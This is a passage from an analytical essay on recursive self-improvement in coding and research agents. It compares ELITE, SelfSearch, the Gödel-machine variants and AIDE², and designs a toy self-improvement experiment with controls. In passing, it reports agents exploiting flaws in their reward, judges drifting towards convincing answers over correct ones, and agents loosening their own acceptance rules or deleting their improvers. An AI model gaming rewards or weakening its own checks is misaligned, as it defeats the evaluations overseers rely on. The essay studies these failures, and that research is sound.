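An agent that codes well may still produce weak successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses which agent to modify by the combined record of that agent and all its descendants. This branch is called a clade, a term that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* traces to the biologist Huxley. Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks, but A and its descendants together have solved only 40 of 100. Agent B has solved 5 of 10, and its branch 55 of 100. The search will usually modify B. This favours agents whose changes lead to good successors, which none of the contests in the previous section did. But all the task results still come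 from a benchmark that people wrote.

### ELITE merges changes by reading their code

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed the benchmark from the search. Their system, ELITE, runs for ten generations, each with the following steps:

1. A language model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven separate improvements.
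2. The system implements each improvement in its own copy of the same parent.
3. Scripts discard copies that fail basic validity checks.
4. The model reads a summary of each remaining copy and studies a few in full. It works out which ideas fit together, which overlap and which conflict, then writes a compatible set into a fresh copy of the parent.
5. The merged version replaces the parent if it passes stricter validity checks. Otherwise the parent stays.

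In one generation, one copy of the agent had learned to report whether a shell command succeeded, and another had learned to read long output without stalling. Ren and colleagues tested both copies with a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed with error code 7. The first copy timed out. The second returned every line but no error code, and a version that merged the two copies returned both the lines and the error code.

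Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, starting all three from the same agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores in this table are averages over three runs.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks (%) | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) | Task attempts during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
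| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 810 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 800 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 0 |
| ELITE without validity checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 0 |

Sixty tasks are too few to rank the three systems on SWE-bench Pro. If an agent solves a proportion p of all such tasks, its score on a random sample of n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For ELITE this is √(0.856 × 0.144/60), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead of 2.7 points is fewer than two tasks. Averaging three runs removes only part of this error, because every run used the same 60 tasks. The rise from 60.0% to 85.6% is more than three times the standard error of the difference, which is much too large to be sampling error.

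The comparison on SWE-bench Pro also favours the scored systems, since they had used those 60 tasks to choose their agents. On the other two benchmarks, which none of the systems had used, both scored systems finished within 1.3 points of the starting agent, while ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points. With only 50 tasks in each test, the standard error of a single score is between 6 and 7 points, so neither gain is convincing alone. But ELITE also gained 8.7 and 11.3 points on these benchmarks with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus.

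One variant of ELITE used a score to choose among the seven copies instead of merging them. It tested each copy on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and selected the best. In a single run it reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, higher than any system in the table, but only 62.0% on Polyglot, slightly below the starting agent. It may have become better at the tasks used to select it without becoming a better programmer.

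The validity checks were essential, although they don't measure skill. They test whether the code compiles, its tools load, and the change stays within permitted files. The stricter set also runs the agent through a few prepared situations to check that it calls tools in the right order and eventually stops. With neither set, ELITE's final score was about the same as its starting score on SWE-bench Pro and much lower than its starting scores on the other two benchmarks.

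In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the checks rejected seven of 48 copies, six of them by mistake, and two of seven merged versions. Even a few correct rejections can matter a great deal because ELITE keeps only one line of descent and has no archive of older agents to return to. If a broken agent passes the checks, every later version starts from its code.

### SelfSearch learns from the work of editing itself

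ELITE examines source code for faults. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) instead gives agents records of earlier attempts at self-modification. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, every tool it used, what happened, and the resulting code changes. If an edit failed or a tool returned only part of a long file, the next agent can see this and build a better tool.

The search keeps two lines of agents for ten generations. One line is instructed to emphasise adding capabilities, and the other to emphasise changing course when a plan fails. In each generation, an agent reads the latest record from both lines, edits a copy of itself and runs whatever checks it chooses. The copy then becomes the next editor. The search uses no benchmark tasks, and the agents have no network access. A fixed program outside their reach runs the model, enforces limits and keeps the records.

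One record was too long for the agent to read in full, so it wrote a text-search tool with a limit on its output. On a benchmark task, a later agent used the tool to find the code that called a function the agent had just repaired. Editing its own code is a programming task, so it can give an agent practice for other programming tasks.

Yang and colleagues ran the search with two model families. In each, a stronger model made the edits and a cheaper one attempted the benchmark tasks.

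| Benchmark | GPT-5.6: start (%) | Capability line | Adaptive line | DeepSeek V4: start (%) | Capability line | Adaptive line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

The average of the two lines rose in all six comparisons, though most gains were small. The largest gain by a single line was ten more tasks out of 89, on Terminal-Bench, while the other line in the same search gained one. The DeepSeek capability agent solved 73.0% of Terminal-Bench under the original settings and 82.0% with more reasoning and higher limits. The higher score equals the best of nine established scaffolds using the same model. The search that produced the agent cost $4.03.

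Yang and colleagues also compared SelfSearch with two searches that chose agents by their scores on ten tasks. SelfSearch cost less than either and produced agents of about the same quality. This is weak evidence against scoring in general, because chance strongly affects a score from only ten tasks.

They then removed the records in one set of runs. In another, the original agent read the records and made every edit, even after the agent it was editing had changed.

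| Version | GPT-5.6, average on SWE-bench Verified (%) | DeepSeek V4, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| No records | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2 | 86.7 |

Both changes lowered the average slightly with both models. Each percentage covers 240 attempts, 120 by each line. The full system succeeded in four more attempts than the version with a fixed editor when both used GPT-5.6, and in seven more when both used DeepSeek. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, especially as each figure comes from a single search.

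The GPT-5.6 agents also illustrate a risk of learning only from self-modification. From the sixth generation onwards, they spent much of their effort on a tool for reading their own records. They built it, copied it between lines, limited its output, and added filters and links. Neither final agent used it on any of 269 benchmark tasks. The tool may still have helped them edit themselves, as better logs help the agent in Zhou and colleagues' example, and selection by benchmark score would not have favoured keeping it. But without outside tasks, there is little to stop agents from perfecting tools that are useful only for self-modification.

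The GPT-5.6 agents' instructions may have encouraged this, since they asked for an agent with "greater ability to improve agents, including itself". The instructions for DeepSeek emphasised solving ordinary tasks, and its agents built no such tool. The models also differed, so the comparison does not establish that the wording caused the difference.

### Models that mark their own answers

ELITE and SelfSearch change the scaffold, not the model. Other researchers train the model itself using a reward that it generates. Two methods of doing this need no answer key. The first, used by R-Zero, rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. Zelikman and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment by Huang and colleagues that used a majority vote to choose which of a model's own reasoning to train on. The second method rewards answers in which the model has high confidence.

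A simple calculation shows why such training can help at first. Suppose that on seven questions out of ten, a model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one otherwise. Its average accuracy is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

If training makes the model always give the answer it used to give most often, accuracy rises to 70%. The model gains 16 percentage points without learning any new facts, because it no longer strays from its most common answer when that answer is right. But on the other three questions, where its most common answer is wrong, accuracy falls from 40% to zero. The model now gives the same wrong answer to each of them every time, so another round of voting cannot correct them.

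Further training can do more harm. A model that answers "0" to every question is perfectly consistent and can be completely confident. If training leads to this behavior, the reward stays at its maximum while accuracy collapses. Real training questions are messier than this example, but the pattern fits R-Zero's early plateau and the collapse that tends to follow when the reward has no external check.

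### Evaluators that change during the search

A learned judge can avoid this drift if something outside the system checks the judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that improves agents and their judges together. The search runs in periods. During each one, a single unchanging judge scores every agent while the search produces possible replacements for that judge. At the end, a replacement takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge.

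Deleting scores means that some agents must be evaluated again, so the periods between checkpoints grow longer as the search continues to limit this repetition. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, a search of 100 evaluations needs at most 200 repeats. Changing the evaluator after every evaluation could require thousands.

The method lets agents improve at work that a script cannot grade. In an accompanying post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report on agents that write scientific papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best writing agent, compared with 21.8% for an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. One of the reviewers came from their own search, but acceptance also rose among the other three. Human reviewers might not agree. On proofs, their best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built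 system, but it earned full marks less often.

The evaluators also had biases that the examples did not reveal. AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them, while still testing the new reviewers on the original examples. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with both kinds of paper.

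A learned evaluator can help even where tests exist. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, adding an AI code reviewer to the search raised the final agent's score from 75.0% to 82.1%. But people still supplied the known answers, and Iacob and colleagues think some of these must remain to stop the system from drifting. They accept that this also limits the evaluators to what those answers can measure.

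### Where the judgement now sits

ELITE and SelfSearch have no answer key of this kind during the search, yet most of their changes were sensible. The most likely reason is that the language model learned from a vast amount of human writing, including programs, manuals and discussions of what makes code good or bad. Ren and colleagues credit the model's programming knowledge with finding faults such as missing error codes. So although the search uses no score, it starts with a great deal of outside information.

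The tools the agents built support this explanation. The starting agents in both systems could change a file only by rewriting all of it. SelfSearch agents soon added ways to search text, view selected lines and replace an exact passage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these resemble designs researchers had already found useful for coding agents. STOP's improvers likewise adopted genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, both already decades old. But GPT-4 also proposed some scaffolding methods that researchers published only after its training data ended, so a model can combine old ideas in ways it has not read about.

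The STOP experiment comes closest to a direct test of how much the model matters. With the same loop and the same score, GPT-4's improvers got better while the weaker models' improvers got worse. ELITE's gains on SWE-bench Pro also depended on the model: 25.6 points with DeepSeek and 12.3 with Qwen. Models differ in many ways besides what they know about programming, but the loop alone clearly does not supply the ability to improve.

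A model that already knows what a good editing tool looks like still benefits from writing one into its scaffold, because it can then use the tool on every task without reinventing it. Other models can use the tool too. Scaffolds that Yang and colleagues developed with GPT-5.6 raised DeepSeek's score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.7% to 83.3% and 85.0%. Part of what looks like self-improvement is therefore a transfer of knowledge from the model's weights to the scaffold's code.

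The fixed weights also explain why these systems can avoid the collapse that can occur in models trained on their own votes. When a model trains on its own judgements, its errors can change how it judges. In ELITE and SelfSearch, a bad edit can damage the tools and instructions, but it cannot change the knowledge of good code in the model's weights. This gives the agent a standard that it cannot rewrite, much like the protected code that Lenat added to EURISKO.

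People supplied some of the standards more directly. ELITE's instructions tell the model to prefer a few changes that reinforce one another and to avoid piling up extra stages. Researchers refined SelfSearch's instructions over several pilot searches by reading what the agents did and changed. They did not look at benchmark results, but they could still favour wording that led to promising behaviour. An experimenter who tunes a simulated world until its agents look cleverer does something similar.

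SelfSearch comes close to Mahoney's September conditions. Its agents receive no outside data once the search begins, they know the goal, and they can test their offspring. The parent decides what its child will be, and the only check is that the child runs. But SelfSearch fits the conditions this closely only if the language model counts as part of the starting program. In June Mahoney had excluded simulations that give agents outside information on how to improve, and a model trained on human advice about programming contains such information. In the complexity bound, P₁ already includes billions of learned parameters. A closed system that starts with so much knowledge can improve for a long time without discovering anything new, whereas agents in a toy world would start with almost none.

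### Whether later agents improve faster

Luo and colleagues note that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without any recursion, as the hill-climber with a fixed step did. Later agents can therefore perform better than earlier ones without improving any faster.

ELITE's scores do not show whether its later agents were also better improvers. In the run that Ren and colleagues followed in detail, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more raised it only to 86.7%, with two temporary falls. This slowdown does not prove that the improver stopped getting better, because the easiest faults may have been fixed first and there is less room to improve near the top of a scale. When Ren and colleagues started from a more developed agent with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, progress was steadier. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to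 73.3% after the first accepted change, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. Neither run had a control in which the original agent made all the edits.

The Darwin Gödel Machine did include this control, and it provides the best evidence that later agents are better editors. When the original agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 points, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not require a better editor. The other 11 points suggest that the evolved agents did help. New agents were also more likely to keep the ability to edit code in the full system, where 51.3% did so, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did the editing. But these results do not come from repeated runs on SWE-bench, where a single search takes about two weeks. SelfSearch points in the same direction, but its effect is too small to settle the question.

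*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Its system, AIDE², improves an agent that does research tasks such as training models and designing algorithms. A second agent proposes changes to the first agent's code, and the system keeps a new version only if it scores higher on hidden data within the same budget. Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed changes, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

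The gains carried over to four benchmarks that were not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. On a separate set of programming tasks, it exploited flaws in its reward in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting agent. But the engineers' agent proposed every change during the eight days. The main run therefore shows that a fixed improver produced better agents, but it did not test whether those agents were better at making improvements.

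To find out, Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test". They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had it improve a copy of itself for another 50. In separate runs, the engineers' agent improved the same copy. They ran each setup three times. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 when the newer agent made the improvements and 0.782 when the engineers' agent did. Runs with the newer agent came close to their final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers judged the test inconclusive.

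The test also set a high standard, because the newer agent had to beat an improver built on two years of human work rather than the simple agent its own line started from. It could have become much better at improving agents than that ancestor and still only matched the engineers' agent. A third set of runs, with the ancestor as the improver, would show whether the line had become any better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues found even a few more runs of the existing comparison too expensive, but a world of small programs could repeat it thousands of times.

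## What a convincing toy experiment would have to contain

The design below combines a world of small programs with an agent that judges its own successors and starts out knowing almost nothing. None of the systems described so far has all three features. Nobody has run this design, and its sizes are only illustrative.

### A world in which foresight pays

One agent lives on a ring of 64 patches and can see all of them. Each patch has a short random program that determines when food appears there. Food lasts for one tick, and the agent eats it only if it is already standing on the patch, so it has to predict where food will appear and set off in time. Some patches follow simple rhythms, such as food every third tick. Others depend on what recently happened on neighbouring patches. Now and then a patch gets a new program, so the agent can't rely on a memorised timetable.

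The patches need a wide range of difficulty because most PolyWorld populations stopped improving once they could forage well enough. In this experiment, even a good forager misses food on patches whose pattern it has not worked out. Nobody scores its predictions, although the designer has designed the world so that prediction helps.

Processor time and memory are scarce. The agent gets 1,000 instructions per tick, and each unit of food adds 1,000 more. It has 4,096 bytes of memory, enough for its own code, one edited copy, one older version and a short record of where food appeared. With unlimited time, the agent could try every program, and a faster method would bring no advantage.

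An agent that finds no food still gets its 1,000 instructions, so it never starves and there is no selection by survival. The experimenter runs several hundred worlds with one agent each and reports all of them, including those in which the agent breaks itself.

### An improver that the agent can rewrite

The language has the features that help BFF programs survive random changes, and it lets an agent read every byte of its own code. The agent cannot write to the code it is running, but it can copy that code into spare memory, edit any part of the copy, test it, and hand control to it. Every change therefore passes through a single "hand over" instruction, which gives the experimenter a complete record.

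*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) would not call this autonomous self-modification, because the agent gets its own code from the environment. But Mahoney let the designer choose the language, and he was asking who judges the changes.

The agent starts with an improver that works as follows:

1. It copies the agent's code and changes a few bytes.
2. It runs the old and new versions on the stored record and counts how much food each would have caught per 1,000 instructions.
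3. It hands control to the copy if the copy did at least as well.
4. It keeps the previous version for a while and restores it if food income falls.

Ties have to pass in step 3 because an edit to the improver usually leaves foraging unchanged at first. Step 4 borrows from the success-story algorithm and gives a better improver time to prove useful. An edit can still pass both checks by luck. *PACE* (2026) addresses this with a sequential test, like the one Stockfish's developers use, that takes about ten lines of code. In its experiments, the test reduced the number of changes accepted by luck to almost zero.

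Steps 2 to 4 are the acceptance rule. The rule is stored in the same memory as the rest of the agent, so a copy of the agent can contain a different rule. Recent systems usually keep the rule where the agent can't change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents edit both the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes. But in their main experiments, fixed code outside the agents evaluated them and selected the parents.

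### Why chance alone will not produce the improver

Suppose one part of the improver needs 40 exact bytes. A random draw has one chance in 256^40, or about 10^96, of being right. A computer making a trillion draws a second since the universe began would have made about 4 × 10^29. Many different sequences might do the same job, but even if only 20 of the bytes mattered, the odds would be about one in 10^48. By comparison, a self-replicator in BFF needs only about three bytes' worth of information.

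Stepping stones make the search feasible. If the 40 bytes consist of ten four-byte pieces, and the agent keeps each piece once it appears, each piece takes about 4.3 billion draws on average, and all ten take about 43 billion. The designer would not have to know the route. Lehman and colleagues report that the Avida programs that evolved EQU did so in unpredictably different ways, using between 17 and 43 instructions.

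But each piece of the improver must be useful by itself, and something has to preserve it. Until the agent has an acceptance rule, only selection by the world can do that, so an experiment without a seeded improver would have to begin with a population that breeds and dies. Its agents might first evolve memory, then prediction, then a way to compare two predictions, which they could later use to compare two versions of themselves. The experimenter would turn off births and deaths once agents were judging their own copies. This version could easily fail, since Avida never produced EQU when only EQU earned a reward. It therefore makes sense to try the seeded version first.

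### Whether the seed smuggles in the designer's test

The seed does contain a standard that a person wrote, since it prefers versions that catch more food. Mahoney's September wording allows this.

The experimenter can find out how much the seed contributes by comparing several. One might count food, another might count correct predictions, and a deliberately poor one might judge each copy on a single tick. If only the most carefully written rule leads to improvement, the improvement is mostly due to its designer. If agents that start with the poor rule replace it with a better one and catch up with the others, they have added something the designer did not supply.

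It also helps if the seed's standard for judging improvement differs from the observer's. The agent counts food on its own ring, so if it also gets better at unrelated problems, nobody selected it for that improvement.

### The observer's measure

Legg and Hutter's measure, which Mahoney had considered, is broad enough for this experiment. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

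Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ.

Here π is the agent. An environment μ receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. For example, it might toss two coins each round and reward the agent for guessing the number of heads. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment of 10 bits counts four times as much as one of 12 bits.

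The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which rules out a plain average. They also favour agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates it by generating random programs in BF, the eight-symbol language on which BFF is based, and using each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so simpler environments automatically get more weight. Each program may run for 1,000 steps per round, and about 90% finish within that limit. A random first bit determines whether to reverse the sign of all rewards, so an agent that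 acts at random scores zero on average.

One recommendation is to test two versions of an agent on the same sample of environments, so that neither gets an easier set. Suppose each version's estimated score has a variance of 100, and the two scores have a covariance of 80 when the versions share a sample. The difference between the scores then has a variance of 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40, compared with 200 for separate samples.

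When Legg and Veness tested agents for 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents finished in the expected order. The most sophisticated, MC-AIXI, came first, but it lost its lead in shorter tests because it learns slowly. The toy experiment should therefore use tests of several lengths.

The choice of programming language also affects the scores. For example, a language built around lists makes environments that involve lists more common. The experimenter should test agents in at least two languages, neither of which controls the food. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity that justifies the weights. Reporting results separately for short and long environment programs would let readers apply other weights.

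Mahoney's *Generic Compression Benchmark* could serve as a second measure. It tests how well programs compress a million strings from random Turing machines, and compressing them well requires predicting them. But it does not test whether an agent can explore or act. Its results also show how people can tailor a program to a general test. The compressor paq8k3 reduced the data to about 95% of the size that a reference program achieved, and to about 88% after an entrant added a preprocessing step apparently written for this benchmark's format.

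Every million ticks, the experimenter copies each agent to a separate machine for testing, so that the results don't reach the original agents. An adapter there presents observations as patterns on the ring and rewards as food. The copy may learn and edit itself during the test. The experimenter then deletes it and sends nothing back to the original. The experimenter must also avoid tuning the world to the scores, and should make any adjustments in pilot worlds that do not count towards the results.

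### Controls for luck and computing power

Scores can rise even when nothing improves. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which an acceptance rule compares noisy scores of equally good programs and keeps each one that sets a new high score. On average, after 99 proposals, the rule will have accepted 4.2 of them, and the highest score will exceed the first by about 2.5 standard deviations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, luck alone produces an apparent gain of about 10 points, which on average would disappear in a fresh test.

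The random-search control repeatedly draws new foraging code at random and keeps whatever catches the most food. It can execute as many instructions as the agent uses for foraging, editing and testing combined. An agent that can't beat this control gains nothing from its improver.

In the scrambled control, the agent proposes and tests copies as usual, but whenever it hands over to one, the world substitutes a random choice from its recent copies. The number and timing of changes stay the same, but the agent's judgement no longer affects which copy takes over. The random choice should include only copies that run, because otherwise the control would soon break down and be too easy to beat. Chen and colleagues found that only 17 of 90 studies describing their systems as recursively self-improving reported a control with random or missing feedback.

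In the frozen control, agents can change their foraging code but not their improver. This is much like the Darwin Gödel Machine runs in which the first agent made every change. Zhang and colleagues used such a control in *Hyperagents*. The full system's best agents reached a median score of 0.710 at predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, compared with 0.0 with a fixed improver. This shows that changing the improver helps over a whole run, but it does not directly compare an early improver with a late one, because the two runs soon produce different agents for their improvers to work on.

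### Giving two improvers the same starting agent

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the first improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good. More runs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

To test for recursion, the experimenter therefore gives the first and the latest improver identical copies of a starting agent and the same amount of computation, then compares the agents' gains on the observer's measure. Chen and colleagues found that only four of 26 studies claiming a better improver made this comparison with matched budgets. In one, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

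Zhang and colleagues also took improvers that had developed on paper review and robot tasks and had them work on a new problem, grading Olympiad mathematics solutions. Each improver had 50 attempts.

| What they transplanted | Median gain in marking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the code that solves tasks | 0.100 |
| Only the improver | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is good evidence that the improver itself had become better. But the starting agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the gain may come from learning to fix that.

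In the toy world, an agent may mix its foraging code and its improver so thoroughly that the experimenter can't separate them. The whole agent can then act as the improver and work on a copy of the starting agent in its memory. The experimenter should give agents equal instruction budgets, because a later agent eats more in its own world and can run more instructions there, so it might improve faster without being a better improver. The budget should count every instruction, including those spent on rejected copies.

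The next table uses invented numbers. Each line of agents starts with an observer's score of 20 and accepts 45 changes. The last two columns give the gains from a common starting agent with a billion instructions.

| Outcome | Final score of the line | Gain with first improver | Gain with latest improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| Recursive improvement | 50 | 8 | 14 |

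The final scores cannot distinguish the last two rows. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also accepts a comparable further improvement with less work as a sign of recursive gain. In the last row, for example, the latest improver might reach an 8-point gain after 400 million instructions instead of a billion. To show that the improver keeps getting better, the experimenter would also have to transplant versions from the middle of the run.

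The experiment should run each improver many times to distinguish real differences from chance. If gains vary between worlds with a standard deviation of 6 points, then with three runs of each improver, the difference between their average gains has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a 6-point difference could easily be chance. With 100 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.85 points. The experiment should also use several starting agents, because an improver may work well only on code like its own.

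A better improver might propose better changes or merely reject more of the bad ones. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) recommends reporting the quality of proposed changes before and after screening, which would distinguish the two.

### What would count as failure

The experiment fails to show improvement if the agents' scores rise no more than they do under random search or with scrambled acceptance decisions. If the scores rise more, but the latest improver is no better at improving agents than the first, the agents have improved, but not recursively. Letting agents edit everything leads to two other failures.

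An agent can loosen its own acceptance rule. Suppose a copy accepts every change but forages exactly as its parent does. It ties with the parent and replaces it. If the edit also removed the check that restores older versions, nothing inside the agent will reverse it. The agent then accepts more and more changes while the observer's measure stays flat or falls.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models trained on their own judge's verdicts. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. But in *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that adapted along with the model it judged improved slightly on an outside benchmark, from 92.6% to 94.0%.

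To tell whether a new acceptance rule is better than the old one, the experimenter can run both on the same stored candidates, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* suggests. Suppose that 30 of 100 candidates are real improvements by the observer's measure. The old rule accepts 36 candidates, including 24 of the real improvements. The new rule accepts 90, including 28. It finds four more improvements, but only 31% of the changes it accepts are good, compared with 67% before. The observer's measure has to come from outside the agent because, as *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) points out, any judgement of a changed criterion depends on the criterion used to make it.

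An agent can also delete its improver. Testing copies uses instructions that could go towards foraging, so a copy without an improver may catch more food and win the comparison. It will then never change again. Protecting the improver would leave the designer in control of part of the acceptance rule, so it is better to count how many agents delete it. A rule that judged copies over a longer period might preserve the improver, but it would take more computation.

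### Worlds that can damage an agent's code

In this design, nothing on the ring can alter the agent's code. Legg and Hutter's measure also assumes this, because agent and environment exchange only actions, observations and rewards. An agent could get a high score without learning to protect itself. *OpenAI Gym environments where the AI is a part of the environment* calls this the anvil problem, because an agent outside its world can't drop an anvil on its own circuits. It proposes worlds without this protection, such as a grid with objects that flip random bytes in the agent's code, or a computer on which an "antivirus" kills a random program every second.

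A second version could store the agent's code on the ring, where some patches damage it. Foresight would then include predicting which patches are dangerous. Damage might also lead an unseeded improver to develop the intermediate abilities it needs. An agent that repairs itself has to keep a backup, compare it with its running code and copy bytes from the backup. It could later use the same abilities to make an edited copy of its code and compare it with the original.

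However, damage also makes changes that the agent did not make itself, and agents that cannot repair themselves stop working. This brings back some survival selection and removes the sole authority Mahoney wanted the parent to have. The experimenter should therefore start with the protected version, add damage later, and record damaged bytes separately from the agent's own edits.

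## What a toy result would show about real AI systems

Mahoney saw the lack of a toy model as a reason to doubt that humans were close to real self-improvement. The value of any future toy model therefore depends partly on whether that reasoning is sound.

### The case for Mahoney's inference

He compared self-improvement with evolution. Genetic algorithms can produce working designs through variation and selection in simulated worlds far simpler than biology, so anyone can watch the process work on a laptop. If agents could improve themselves by their own judgement, and that process were as general as evolution, a small version should work too.

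Hidden human help is also easier to find in a toy system. Someone who saw only EURISKO's tournament results would not know that Lenat deleted its bad heuristics every morning. In a laboratory with hundreds of researchers, a person might be supplying the judgement in many more places.

How much weight the absence deserves depends on how likely researchers were to have found a toy by now. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that recursive self-improvement is possible or impossible in real AI systems, and that no toy would work if it is impossible. Suppose also that if it is possible, researchers have searched so thoroughly that they had only a 10% chance of missing a toy. By Bayes' rule, their failure lowers the probability from 50% to

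0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%.

If they had a 70% chance of missing it, the probability falls only to 41%. These numbers are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the truth, because nobody has run the experiment in the previous section. Few studies that claim to have built a better improver compare it with the old one on equal terms, so researchers could have built a working example without recognising it.

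### Von Neumann's threshold

The absence of a toy example would be even weaker evidence if small agents could not show the effect. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a reason to take this possibility seriously. He observed that factory machines generally make things simpler than themselves, while organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, more complicated ones. He concluded that machines can build others at least as complex as themselves only if they are above a critical level of complexity.

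He designed a machine above this level. A constructor builds whatever a description specifies, and a copier duplicates descriptions. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and attaches the copy to the new machine. If the description covers all three parts, the machine reproduces. If it also lists an extra device, the offspring has that device and passes it on, so a change to the device can spread without damaging reproduction. Without the copier, the first offspring would have no description and could not reproduce.

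Self-improvement may need a similar set of abilities. An agent has to propose useful changes, recognise them, and install them without losing either of the first two abilities. An agent with only some of these abilities might fail to improve, however long it runs.

Some results fit this picture. In Avida, some eight-instruction programs can copy themselves, but no seven-instruction program can. In STOP, only GPT-4's improvers got better over the rounds.

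But a threshold also depends on what the world provides. Von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine on a grid of 29-state cells was enormous, while a minimal copying program in BFF takes four bytes. A designer could similarly lower the threshold for self-improvement by supplying more of the improver at the start, but the result would be weaker evidence about whether agents can develop one themselves.

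Someone who dismisses every failed toy as too simple makes the threshold claim impossible to refute. To make it testable, they have to name the ability the toys lack and predict that adding it will change the outcome.

### Help that Mahoney's conditions exclude

Real developers also work under easier conditions than Mahoney's agents. They test models on benchmarks that people wrote, collect new data, and buy more computers. Mahoney's rules exclude external tests and data, and he expected a toy to improve only up to the limits of its simulation. AI development could therefore speed itself up even if no agent ever improved itself under his rules.

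Anthropic's presentation to investors in November 2026, which Willison (2026) transcribed, gives an example. Its co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. If a model needs 100 units, a fourfold multiplier cuts this to 25. The company could instead use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers compound, so a further 1.5-fold multiplier would raise the 400 to 600.

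A model that finds such multipliers improves the process that produces its successor. But to confirm that a multiplier works, someone has to train models with and without it and compare them on a test. Brown also expects Claude, Anthropic's model, to discover multipliers entirely by itself, at a growing rate. Anthropic is selling shares, so it has a financial interest in this forecast. Even if the forecast comes true, the models will have computers and tests that the toy agents lack.

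Mahoney's inference therefore fails as an argument against recursive self-improvement in general, but it still has some force against the narrower claim that an isolated program could keep improving without new data or anyone else's tests. A toy experiment would examine that claim directly.

### What a successful toy would establish

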